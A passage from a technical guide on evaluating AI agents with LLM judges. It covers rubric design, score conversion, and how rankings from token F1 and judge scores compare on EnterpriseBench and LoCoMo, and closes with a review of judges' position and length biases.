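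The reference can also make a judge's marks worse when there are several good ways to do a task. Verma and colleagues at ServiceNow had judges mark agents' planned tool calls at 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria, then measured how closely the marks matched a program's, with 100% for a perfect match. Showing the judges the correct sequence of calls improved the match for two open models, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues attribute the drops to judges following the reference too closely and marking down plans that differed from it but would have worked.

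A further test, in which the researchers replaced the reference with one from an unrelated task, complicates that explanation. On medium-difficulty requests to one agent model, Gemini's match was 86.4% with the right reference, 86.4% with the wrong one and 92.1% with none. Having a reference seems to have changed how Gemini marked, whatever the reference contained. For an e-mail or a multi-step plan, it is sensible to tell the judge that the reference is only one acceptable version, and to test the prompt with and without the reference.

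The evaluator must also choose between one overall rubric and a separate rubric for each criterion. An e-mail about a new policy needs the right recipient, the right document and a suitable tone, and a single grade of 3 does not show which of these was missing. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build business software, gives the judge a separate rubric and maximum score for each check. Verma and colleagues compared a free-form prompt with a structured one that asked for a mark on each criterion. The structured prompt improved the match by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and agent. For another pairing, the match rose by 3.9 points on easy requests but fell by 0.8 on hard ones.

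Averaging the grades for separate criteria would let a polite tone make up for sending an e-mail to the wrong person, so some criteria should be required for a reply to pass.

The prompt template for Prometheus 2 puts the feedback before the score. A language model writes its output in order, so the feedback can influence the score only if it comes first. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which writing feedback first brought grades closer to human ones. *SaaSBench* puts the score first, followed by a brief explanation. More reasoning may add little for newer judges. In 24 comparisons by Verma and colleagues, switching QwQ-32B's extended reasoning on or off never changed its agreement with the program by more than 0.3 points.

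"GPT-4" is too vague a name for a judge, because OpenAI released several versions. On Feedback Bench, a test set built like the Prometheus training data, grades from the June 2023 and November 2023 versions had a correlation of only 0.753. Even a full name may not be enough. Verma and colleagues used GPT-5.4 with no fixed version string and acknowledge that nobody can rerun their test of whether it favoured its own outputs.

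Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Kim and colleagues had each model grade the same FLASK responses three times at a temperature of 1.0 and measured the agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all the grades are identical. Alpha was 0.84 for GPT-4, 0.79 for the larger Prometheus 2 model and 0.60 for the smaller one. Most evaluators choose a low temperature because it makes grades more repeatable. LlamaIndex and *SaaSBench* use 0, and *BADGER* (2026), a framework for evaluating enterprise systems, uses 0.1. A low temperature does not necessarily make grades more accurate, though. In Verma and colleagues' tests, varying the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 changed the average match with the program by at most 0.6 points.

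Some judge calls return no usable score, so the evaluator needs a rule for handling them. *SaaSBench* drops the affected check from the task's score. Verma and colleagues retried twice and then excluded the remaining failures, about 3.3% of calls. Most of these involved the longest outputs of two agent models. Excluding failures that are concentrated in this way can raise or lower one agent's average without affecting the others. Reporting the number of missing grades for each agent lets readers see whether the failures are concentrated.

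### Converting 1–5 grades to a 0–1 score

Benchmarks often convert rubric scores from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale, and the choice of conversion can change which agent ranks first. Three conversions are easy to confuse. The formula (score − 1)/4 turns a 1 into 0 and a 5 into 1. Dividing the score by 5 also turns a 5 into 1, but it turns a 1 into 0.2. A pass rate is the share of replies that score at or above a chosen threshold, here 4.

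Suppose a judge grades two agents on the same ten tasks. Agent A is usually mediocre, while agent B is either perfect or useless.

| | Ten grades | Mean grade | (score − 1)/4 | score/5 | Pass at 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.3 | 0.575 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Agent B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Agent A scores higher on both formulas, but agent B has the higher pass rate. When every task has a grade, the two formulas always rank agents in the same order because both only rescale the mean grade. However, a score from one formula can't be compared with a score from the other. If one team publishes A's 0.575 and another publishes B's 0.60, B appears to be ahead, although A has the higher mean grade.

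The formulas can also rank agents differently if an agent sometimes crashes and the evaluator enters 0 for those runs, because score/5 gives a wrong answer (a score of 1) 0.2 more than a crash, while (score − 1)/4 gives both 0.

Whether to convert the grades to a pass rate or an average depends on how useful a middling reply is. On the leave question, a 3 means that the employee still does not know the answer, so the pass rate is the better summary. A draft e-mail graded 3 might need only a small correction, and an average gives it some credit. However, averaging treats every step on the scale as equal. In the leave rubric, the step from 1 to 2 separates a false answer from a harmless one, while the step from 4 to 5 may concern a single date.

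The pass rate, however, can change sharply with the strictness of the judge. If a more lenient judge raised each of agent A's 3s to a 4, its pass rate would jump from 0.30 to 1.00, while its score under (score − 1)/4 would rise only from 0.575 to 0.75. Even judges that rank agents alike often differ in strictness. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same 2,070 agent runs. Their average scores for each agent set-up on the 1-to-5 measure had a correlation of 0.980, but one judge was stricter than the other.

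When Verma and colleagues converted their three-point marks to pass or fail, the new ranking of the judges barely correlated with the old one (Spearman correlation 0.03). The conversion moved every half mark (0.5) towards the program's verdict, which favoured judges that gave many half marks.

The EnterpriseBench scores suggest how the rubric grades were converted to a 0–1 scale. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, one of the Llama 3.1 8B agents scores 0.04 overall and 0.00 on business operations. Score/5 gives every graded answer at least 0.20, so it could produce these figures only if most of the agent's runs had counted as 0 without a grade. The other candidates are (score − 1)/4 and a pass rate. A pass rate is more likely if GPT-4 applied the tutorial's rubric, which gives a relevant but mistaken answer a 3. The formula (score − 1)/4 converts a 3 to 0.5, so an average of 0.04 would allow such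 answers on at most 8% of the tasks.

Commercial tools also convert grades. AWS's *Amazon Nova Micro*, a page of judge prompts for Amazon's model-evaluation service, describes a five-point scale for logical coherence, which the service normalises in its output and report. AWS also has a helpfulness prompt with a six-point scale. An evaluator who compares scores from different tools needs to know both the original scale and the conversion formula.

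### Judges in use in late 2026

Most judges in 2026 benchmarks are general-purpose models. *SaaSBench* uses Claude Sonnet 4.5. Verma and colleagues tested that model alongside GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B and two sizes of GPT-OSS. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* averages the scores from its Qwen and Gemini judges, neither of which is told which model produced the run. In *BADGER*, evaluators calibrate each custom judge against a small set of human-labelled examples before using it.

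Prometheus 2 still has users. Prometheus-Eval's Hugging Face page for *prometheus-7b-v2.0* shows 13,776 downloads in a month. A company can run this 7-billion-parameter model on its own hardware, so staff records and customer emails need not leave its systems. The weights stay the same until the company changes them, so it can repeat an evaluation a year later. The model is also small enough that running it on every output takes little compute.

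Open general-purpose models such as GPT-OSS-120B and QwQ-32B now offer the same privacy and fixed version as Prometheus 2, though they need more hardware. They are also more flexible, since Prometheus 2 can only grade from 1 to 5 or choose between two responses. Kim and colleagues trained it on texts of at most 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too short for a long agent transcript. The licence also needs checking, because Kim and colleagues allow commercial use of the models in the paper, but Prometheus-Eval adds on the model page that they are subject to OpenAI's terms for generated data.

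Prometheus 2 7B is still worth trying on a labelled sample if the answers are short, the rubric has a single criterion and the budget is tight. A team with the hardware to run a larger open model should test the larger model first.

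## Comparing the two rankings: the EnterpriseBench results

Once every answer has both scores, an evaluator can average each score by agent and compare the two rankings. Outsiders can do this for EnterpriseBench because its appendix gives F1 and GPT-4's rubric score for the same agents in each department. Vishwakarma and colleagues at Fujitsu Research presented the benchmark at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, but did not measure how well the two sets of scores agree. The correlations and averages below are new calculations from their published figures.

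### The agents and the tables

The 500 tasks come from five departments: human resources (HR), IT, software engineering, sales and business operations. A task requires three tools on average. Ten experts tried out draft tasks and rated how realistic they were. They found 80% suitable, and the team dropped the rest.

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results don't help in choosing a model to buy today, but they still show how two scoring methods rated the same work.

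Each model ran in two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and DSPy. The LangChain agents saw two worked examples with every model call, while DSPy chose its examples through an optimisation step. Within each framework there were four planning conditions:

- no planning
- chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step
- ReAct, in which it alternates between reasoning and using tools
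- gold planning, in which it receives a correct plan

Combining five models, two frameworks and four conditions gives forty agents. Most of the comparisons below use ReAct, the best condition in which the agent plans for itself.

Another benchmark with the same name, *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), tests strategic decisions with simulated consulting interviews, a supply-chain game and a project-planning simulator. It is unrelated to the Fujitsu benchmark, and its scores are for different agents and tasks.

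### Kendall's tau-b and Cohen's kappa

Kendall's tau-b measures how similarly two scores rank a set of agents. It looks at every pair of agents. A pair is concordant if both scores favour the same agent and discordant if they favour different ones. The formula is

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

where C is the number of concordant pairs, D the number of discordant pairs and N the number of all pairs. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on the first and second score. Five agents make ten pairs. If there are no ties, tau-b is simply (C − D)/10, and each swap of two neighbouring agents lowers it by 0.2.

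The Sales tasks under LangChain ReAct give the lowest value in the whole benchmark.

| Model | F1 | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| o1-mini | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Of the ten pairs of models, three are concordant, six are discordant, and one, GPT-4o and o1-mini, is tied on F1. Tau-b is therefore (3 − 6)/√(9 × 10), or −0.32. GPT-4o ties for first on F1 but ranks last on judge score, while Llama 8B ranks last on F1 but second on judge score.

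Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement on single answers, has this formula:

kappa = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random.

*REMem* (2026) contains enough detail for a worked example. People and an LLM judge marked the same 100 answers to questions from LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. The people passed 71 answers, the judge passed 74, and they agreed on 93. Chance agreement is 0.74 × 0.71 + 0.26 × 0.29, or 0.60, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.82. In five of the seven disagreements, the judge passed answers that the people had failed for incomplete lists or mistakes about time. In the other two, the judge rejected valid paraphrases.

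Kappa and tau-b can move in opposite directions. In the earlier invented example of agents A, B and C, kappa was 0.44 and tau-b was 1.00 when all three were equally wordy. When only A was wordy, kappa rose to 0.55 but tau-b dropped to −0.33.

Kappa is the right statistic for deciding whether one score can replace another on individual answers. It needs both labels for every answer, and an evaluator has to choose a pass mark for F1 first. For grades from 1 to 5, a weighted version counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Tau-b is better suited to checking whether the choice of score affects the ranking, and it needs only each agent's average on each score. Vishwakarma and colleagues publish averages but no scores for single answers, so only tau-b can be computed for EnterpriseBench.

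### Agreement within one department

Two frameworks, four planning conditions and five departments give forty small rankings, each of five models. The Sales result above is an extreme case. At the opposite extreme, the software engineering tasks under DSPy with gold planning have a tau-b of 1.00, because both scores rank the models in the same order: o1-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 70B, Claude, Llama 8B.

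Business operations under DSPy ReAct lies between the two, at 0.40. GPT-4o leads clearly on F1, with 0.49 to o1-mini's 0.37, but ranks third with the judge at 0.54, behind o1-mini (0.65) and Claude (0.57). Llama 70B has almost the same F1 as o1-mini (0.36), but its judge score is only 0.23.

Across all forty pairs of F1 and judge rankings, the median tau-b is 0.60 and the mean is 0.59. Only four pairs match exactly. Tau-b is negative for two pairs, both for Sales under LangChain. In one of these, which uses gold planning, Llama 8B ranks last on F1 and first with the judge.

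In 17 of the 40, the top model on F1 differs from the judge's top model, even if a tie for first place counts as a match. About two times in five, then, someone choosing the best agent for one department would have picked a different one depending on which score they used.

Agreement also varies by department. The mean tau-b is 0.78 for software engineering, 0.62 for both HR and IT, 0.55 for business operations and 0.39 for Sales. The judge's scores for Sales are at most 0.27 in every condition, so the models' scores are close together and a small change can reorder them.

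### Averages over the five departments

A company that wants one agent for everything would look at the overall averages, which are the ReAct averages with each department weighted equally.

| Model | LangChain F1 | LangChain judge | DSPy F1 | DSPy judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.292 | 0.314 | 0.338 |
| o1-mini | 0.332 | 0.348 | 0.342 | 0.382 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.266 | 0.302 |
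| Llama 70B | 0.238 | 0.216 | 0.308 | 0.304 |
| Llama 8B | 0.108 | 0.136 | 0.108 | 0.166 |

Under DSPy, the two orders are identical, although Llama 70B is ahead of Claude by only 0.002 on the judge's score. Under LangChain, the top two models swap places, with GPT-4o first on F1 and o1-mini first on the judge's score. They are the only discordant pair, so tau-b is still 0.80.

The tau-b of 0.80 is high largely because of Llama 8B. This model is far behind the other four on both scores, so all four of its pairs are concordant, but those pairs don't help rank the good agents. Removing Llama 8B lowers tau-b to 0.67, and removing Llama 70B as well lowers it to 0.33. The two scores disagree about the winner in the same way in all three calculations.

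Llama 8B has a similar effect on the forty departmental rankings, where leaving it out lowers the mean tau-b from 0.59 to 0.41. Including a very weak agent in a comparison can therefore easily inflate the apparent agreement between two scores.

The change of winner under LangChain ReAct is not a one-off. The next table repeats the calculation for every framework and planning condition.

| Framework | Planning | First on F1 | First with the GPT-4 judge | Tau-b |
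|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | none | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.00 |
| LangChain | chain of thought | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.95 |
| LangChain | ReAct | GPT-4o | o1-mini | 0.80 |
| LangChain | gold | o1-mini | o1-mini | 0.60 |
| DSPy | none | GPT-4o | o1-mini | 0.20 |
| DSPy | chain of thought | GPT-4o | o1-mini | 0.80 |
| DSPy | ReAct | o1-mini | o1-mini | 1.00 |
| DSPy | gold | o1-mini | o1-mini | 0.74 |

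F1 and the judge's scores give different winners in three of the eight conditions, and each time GPT-4o is first on F1 and o1-mini is first with the judge. Pure noise would be less likely to produce changes that all run in the same direction. GPT-4o's wording may be closer to that of the gold answers, which it helped to write, or o1-mini's correct answers may be longer. There is no way to tell without seeing the models' answers.

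Tau-b is also a poor guide to whether the winner changes. LangChain with gold planning has a tau-b of only 0.60 but the same winner on both scores, while two of the conditions at 0.80 have a different winner on each score.

Which framework scores higher can also depend on the metric. With GPT-4o and ReAct, LangChain scores higher on F1 (0.344 to 0.314), but DSPy scores higher with the judge (0.338 to 0.292). Across all ten ReAct agents, the two rankings have a tau-b of 0.72. GPT-4o in LangChain ranks first on F1 and sixth with the judge.

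Other findings do not depend on which score is used. When the agents receive a correct plan instead of planning with ReAct, all ten improve on both measures. Their mean F1 rises from 0.26 to 0.38, and their mean judge score rises from 0.28 to 0.43. Either score therefore supports Vishwakarma and colleagues' main conclusion that poor planning holds these agents back. Because the effect is large and appears in every agent, a scoring method can detect it even if it is too crude to separate the top two.

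### How far to trust these figures

The 500 tasks are split over five departments, so each departmental average is taken over about 100 tasks. The paper's chart of task types suggests a range of roughly 80 to 130. For a pass rate near 0.3 on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 0.046, and partial credit usually makes it somewhat smaller. Many of the gaps in the departmental tables are smaller than 0.046.

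The Sales example depends on such gaps. The judge gives GPT-4o, Llama 70B and Claude scores of 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16, respectively. Treating these scores as equal changes tau-b from −0.32 to 0. It is therefore safer to conclude that F1 and the judge show no agreement on these agents than that one reverses the other's ranking.

The standard error of an average over all 500 tasks is about 0.02 per agent, and about 0.03 for the gap between two agents if their errors are independent. Under LangChain ReAct, GPT-4o leads o1-mini by only 0.012 on F1, so F1 hardly separates them. O1-mini leads by 0.056 on the judge's scores, nearly twice the standard error of the gap. Both agents did the same tasks, which normally makes the estimated gap more precise than this, but calculating how much more precise requires per-task scores. The paper reports neither those scores nor confidence intervals.

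Five agents are also too few for tau-b to mean much by itself. If two scores were unrelated and there were no ties, tau-b would still be at least 0.60 in about 12% of cases and at least 0.80 in about 4%. The forty departmental rankings do not solve this, because they reuse the same five models and the same tasks.

The published tables are also not fully consistent with each other. In 34 of the 40 cases, the overall GPT-4 score in the main results is within 0.01 of the plain average of the five departmental scores, so EnterpriseBench seems to weight the departments equally. The other six cases include all four of GPT-4o's scores under LangChain. With ReAct, its departmental scores average 0.292, but its overall score in the main table is 0.32. Weighting by number of tasks probably does not explain the difference, because Sales, where this agent scored only 0.14, is one of the larger departments.

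If 0.32 is correct, o1-mini still wins with the judge, but its lead shrinks to about 0.03. Tau-b for the ten ReAct agents rises from 0.72 to 0.81, and GPT-4o in LangChain moves from sixth to fourth. The main table also has o1-mini slightly ahead of GPT-4o for LangChain with chain of thought (0.28 against 0.27), which would make four changes of winner instead of three.

One departmental score is odd enough to need checking against the raw outputs. Claude's judge score for HR under LangChain is 0.62 with no planning but 0.13 with a correct plan. Its F1 falls much less, from 0.49 to 0.33. A typo in that one table entry is unlikely, because Claude's overall score of 0.38 is consistent with an HR score of 0.13. The agent may have failed on those tasks for a technical reason, or its output may have changed in a way that the judge scored incorrectly.

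The paper also does not explain how it converted 1–5 grades to 0–1 scores, and the conversion could alter the judge's ranking. It does not define its F1 or specify which text F1 was computed on when a task changed a record. For those tasks, the judge graded the record as read back. If F1 was computed on the agent's closing message, the two scores measured different texts in about 30% of the tasks, and some of the disagreement would come from that difference rather than from any fault in word overlap or in GPT-4.

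### GPT-4, Gemini and the human check

Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the forty agents that GPT-4 graded. The two judges' overall scores differ by 0.02 on average and never by more than 0.06. They rank different models first in only one of the eight conditions, LangChain with chain of thought, where GPT-4 puts o1-mini first by 0.01 and Gemini puts Claude first by 0.02. Under ReAct, both judges put o1-mini first in both frameworks.

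The two judges agree less further down the order. Claude in LangChain with ReAct ranks seventh of the ten ReAct agents with GPT-4 as judge and third with Gemini, although its two scores are close (0.28 and 0.30). Tau-b between the judges over those ten agents is 0.77, about the same as between F1 and GPT-4 (0.72 or 0.81, depending on which GPT-4o figure is right). Between F1 and Gemini it is 0.67. By this measure, replacing one judge with the other changes the order about as much as replacing GPT-4 with F1. The judges agree better on the top agent, which matters more to a buyer.

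Agreement between the judges does not show that either is right. Human experts checked only one agent, o1-mini in LangChain with ReAct. They examined its work on 100 tasks spread evenly over the departments and found 31% correct. For the same agent on all 500 tasks, GPT-4's score is 0.35 and Gemini's is 0.39.

Both judges therefore seem somewhat lenient, Gemini more so, but the evidence is weak. A result of 31 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 40%, which includes both judges' scores. Depending on the conversion, those scores may also include partial credit, in which case they are not percentages of correct answers.

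The agent's F1 of 0.332 is closer to 31% than either judge's score, but this is not evidence that F1 is the better measure. Mean F1 averages partial credit for shared words, so it can be close to the true success rate by accident. In the *REMem* check, people passed 71% of the answers, while mean F1 was only 0.41. The human marks for individual answers had a correlation of 0.55 with F1 and 0.83 with the judge's scores.

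A human check on one agent also cannot settle whether GPT-4o or o1-mini was better under LangChain, which is where the two scores disagree. The experts would have had to mark GPT-4o's answers to the same 100 tasks, and even then, 100 tasks might have been too few to confirm a gap of three to six points.

The choice of judge also affects the benchmark's headline result. According to the abstract, the most capable models complete only 41.8% of tasks. The closest score without a gold plan is 0.41, for o1-mini in DSPy with ReAct and Gemini as judge. The same agent scores 0.38 with GPT-4 as judge. People who did the tasks themselves reached 70%, so agents were well behind under both judges.

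Anyone repeating these calculations should use the numbers from the paper, because several differ on the project's website. There, Vishwakarma and colleagues list Gemini's score for the o1-mini agent as 0.32 instead of 0.39. At 0.32, Gemini's score would almost match the human result, and its apparent leniency would disappear.

### A second case: memory systems on LoCoMo

Research on agent memory compares more systems on more questions. Memory systems store past conversations and retrieve what an agent needs to answer a new question. LoCoMo, the benchmark used in the *REMem* check, has ten long dialogues and 1,540 questions in its usual form. The dialogues are personal conversations, so the results apply only partly to enterprise work.

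In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored six memory systems on LoCoMo with F1 and with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They ran the judge with three prompts, each taken from the work on one of the memory systems.

| System | F1 | MAGMA prompt | Nemori prompt | SimpleMem prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori | 0.502 | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.649 |
| MAGMA | 0.467 | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.665 |
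| MemoryOS | 0.413 | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.552 |
| SimpleMem | 0.268 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| AMem | 0.116 | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.482 |
| MemSkill | 0.082 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.127 |
| Tau-b with F1 | – | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

As in EnterpriseBench, the correlations are fairly high, but the top-ranked system changes. Nemori is first on F1, while MAGMA is first with two of the three judge prompts. The order of AMem and SimpleMem also reverses with every prompt. SimpleMem has more than twice AMem's F1, but the judge scores AMem much higher. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to AMem's tendency to rephrase what it has stored, which word overlap penalises.

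They conclude that the judge's rankings are robust because the order hardly changes from prompt to prompt. The lower four places never change, but first place does, and only the Nemori project's prompt puts Nemori first. The MAGMA prompt likewise puts MAGMA first, and several of the paper's researchers also built MAGMA. The SimpleMem prompt gives some independent support for MAGMA, since it ranks SimpleMem fifth, but MAGMA's lead there is only 0.016. It helps to know where a judge prompt came from before relying on a lead that small.

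*Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem et al., 2026) compares nine methods on LoCoMo, including the paper's own system, also called Mem++, and a variant with an added graph. It also includes a baseline that puts the entire conversation in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini is again the judge. The paper reports results for two answering models, the language models that write the replies from the retrieved text.

With GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, the F1 and judge rankings agree almost completely (tau-b = 0.94), with one discordant pair out of 36 and Mem++ first in both. With GPT-4.1-mini, tau-b falls to 0.72. Nemori ranks first on F1 (53.4) but fourth on judge score, where Mem++ is first (81.5). Mem++ ranks third on F1.

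The weaker methods again raise the correlation. Nemori, Mem++, its graph variant and the whole-conversation baseline take the top four places on both scores with GPT-4.1-mini. Among those four, tau-b is −0.33, but they lie within 1.5 points of one another on F1 and 2.1 points on the judge score, so neither ranking of them is reliable. The remaining methods are far enough behind that both scores rank nearly all of them in the same order.

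With GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model, Mem++ has a higher F1 than Nemori on three of the four question types. The exception is questions about time, where Mem++ has a lower F1 (41.7 to 57.7) but a higher judge score (81.4 to 77.6). With GPT-4o-mini, the two systems have nearly the same F1 on these questions (56.9 and 56.7). Yehia and colleagues infer that the gap comes from how the answers are phrased, not from what the system retrieved.

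That explanation is plausible, because a date can be written correctly in many ways, and a model that changes its date format could lose F1 without losing accuracy. However, the figures for the older methods come from the paper that introduced Nemori, while Yehia and colleagues ran Mem++ themselves. If the two teams used different answering prompts, that could produce the same gap.

Chen and colleagues measured how large such a prompt effect can be. They had GPT-4o-mini read the whole conversation each time and changed only the instruction for answering. F1 on LoCoMo was 18.7 with one published prompt, 36.1 with another and 52.9 with a prompt that asked for terse answers. This 34-point spread is wider than the 30-point gap between the best and worst of the nine methods in the GPT-4.1-mini comparison.

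The choice of judge also matters on LoCoMo. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), four judge models from OpenAI graded the same 595 answers from three memory benchmarks. Kappa among the four was 0.89 on LongMemEval-S, another test of conversational memory, but 0.68 on LoCoMo, the lowest of the three. The sample had equal numbers of answers that the original judge had marked correct and wrong, so a lopsided pass rate does not explain the low kappa.

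Yehia and colleagues also tested their system on OrgMemBench, a set of 73 questions about decisions recorded in a fictional company's documents. Those questions are closer to EnterpriseBench's tasks than LoCoMo's are, but they report only judge scores for OrgMemBench, so readers can't compare the two rankings on it.

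## Known biases of LLM judges and how to test for them

An LLM judge is biased when its grades depend on something other than the quality of the answer, such as the answer's length or the model that wrote it. Random grading errors largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks. A bias can shift one agent's scores in the same direction on every task, which also shifts its average, so bias is an obvious possible cause when a judge and token F1 rank agents differently.

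Three of the best-known biases concern an answer's position in the prompt, its length and its authorship. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces all three to Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study of MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human votes on pairs of answers. In most later measurements, the judge also chose between two chat answers. Enterprise benchmarks usually grade one answer at a time against a gold answer, which removes only some biases.

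### A comparison of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 pairs of chat answers with experts' preferences, JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs with objectively correct labels, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. They measured each judge's agreement with the labels, its agreement with itself over three to five repeats, and its position and length biases.

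The paper uses "exact match" for the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. "Raw agreement" is a clearer name, because the measure doesn't compare an answer with a gold answer. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with a raw agreement of 84.9%. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

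Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If a third of the verdicts would agree by chance, a raw agreement of 0.85 gives a kappa of about 0.78, well above any judge's actual kappa. The rest of the gap probably comes from pairs that people called a tie, which raw agreement leaves out and kappa appears to include. Evaluators who read that a judge "agrees with humans 85% of the time" should therefore check which items the figure covers.

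A judge's rank also depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is the closer comparison for factual workplace tasks because its labels record correctness rather than preference.

### Position

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites evidence that language models make the best use of material at the beginning and end of a prompt. *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (2024) showed that changing the order of the answers could change a ranking.

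To test for position bias, an evaluator shows the judge every pair in both orders. An unbiased judge gives each slot half of the wins. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between a slot's share of wins and one half, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. They also report the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. The table shows some of their results, with repeatability measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

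| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
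| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Across all 21 judges, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also one of the two most repeatable judges, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A biased judge can be repeatable, since one that always chose the first answer would make the same choice every time. Getting the same grades from repeated runs is therefore no evidence that the grades are right.

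The two measures of position can also diverge. MiniMax M2.7 flips on 18% of pairs but has low position bias, because its flips go both ways and nearly cancel out.

Measured position bias depends on how close the answers are and whether the judge may call a tie. In the study of summaries, where the judge had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges two identical answers and allowed ties. No judge's preference for either position exceeded 0.04 on a scale from -1 to 1. One of the five was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed a clear position bias in Norman and colleagues' test.

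Answer order cannot explain a gap between F1 and a judge that grades one answer at a time, but single-answer grading has an order effect of its own. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing a score from a written rubric is like answering a multiple-choice question. They had six open-weight models grade single texts with a five-point rubric and rotated the order of the score descriptions, so that each score appeared equally often in each position.

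With five options, an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Reordering the options changed the top-scoring answer on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Those changes concern the best answer to one prompt, not the average over a whole benchmark. Using the same rubric order for every agent also biases all of their scores in the same way. The effect on a ranking of agents should therefore be much smaller than 15% to 41% suggests, though it could matter for agents with nearly equal scores.

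### Length

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues and, separately, Saito and colleagues reported that LLM judges prefer longer answers. Longer answers often contain more correct detail, so a judge may come to treat length as a sign of quality. A long answer also has more chances to satisfy rubric items.

The latest large measurement suggests that judges' bias toward longer answers has nearly disappeared. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between paired MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict, and the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They warn that they used only one pairwise prompt, and they also suppressed the built-in reasoning of models that have it. The measure has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a judge rewards length more than people do.

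Soumik got a very different result with five of the same models, after having a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. A score of 1 means the judge always preferred the longer version, and -1 means it always preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference for length, at 0.44, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.24. Claude Sonnet 4 scored -0.12 and GPT-4o -0.04. With only 50 pairs, the two negative scores could easily be due to chance, but the two highest are too large to be.

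The tests differ in what besides length could decide the verdict. Ordinary pairs of chat answers also differ in quality, which may outweigh a judge's mild preference for long answers. In Soumik's pairs, the content is the same, so a mild preference can decide the verdict. A third approach is to compare a judge's choices with people's. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer response from 5.3 points less often than people did to 8.3 points more often, depending on the criterion.

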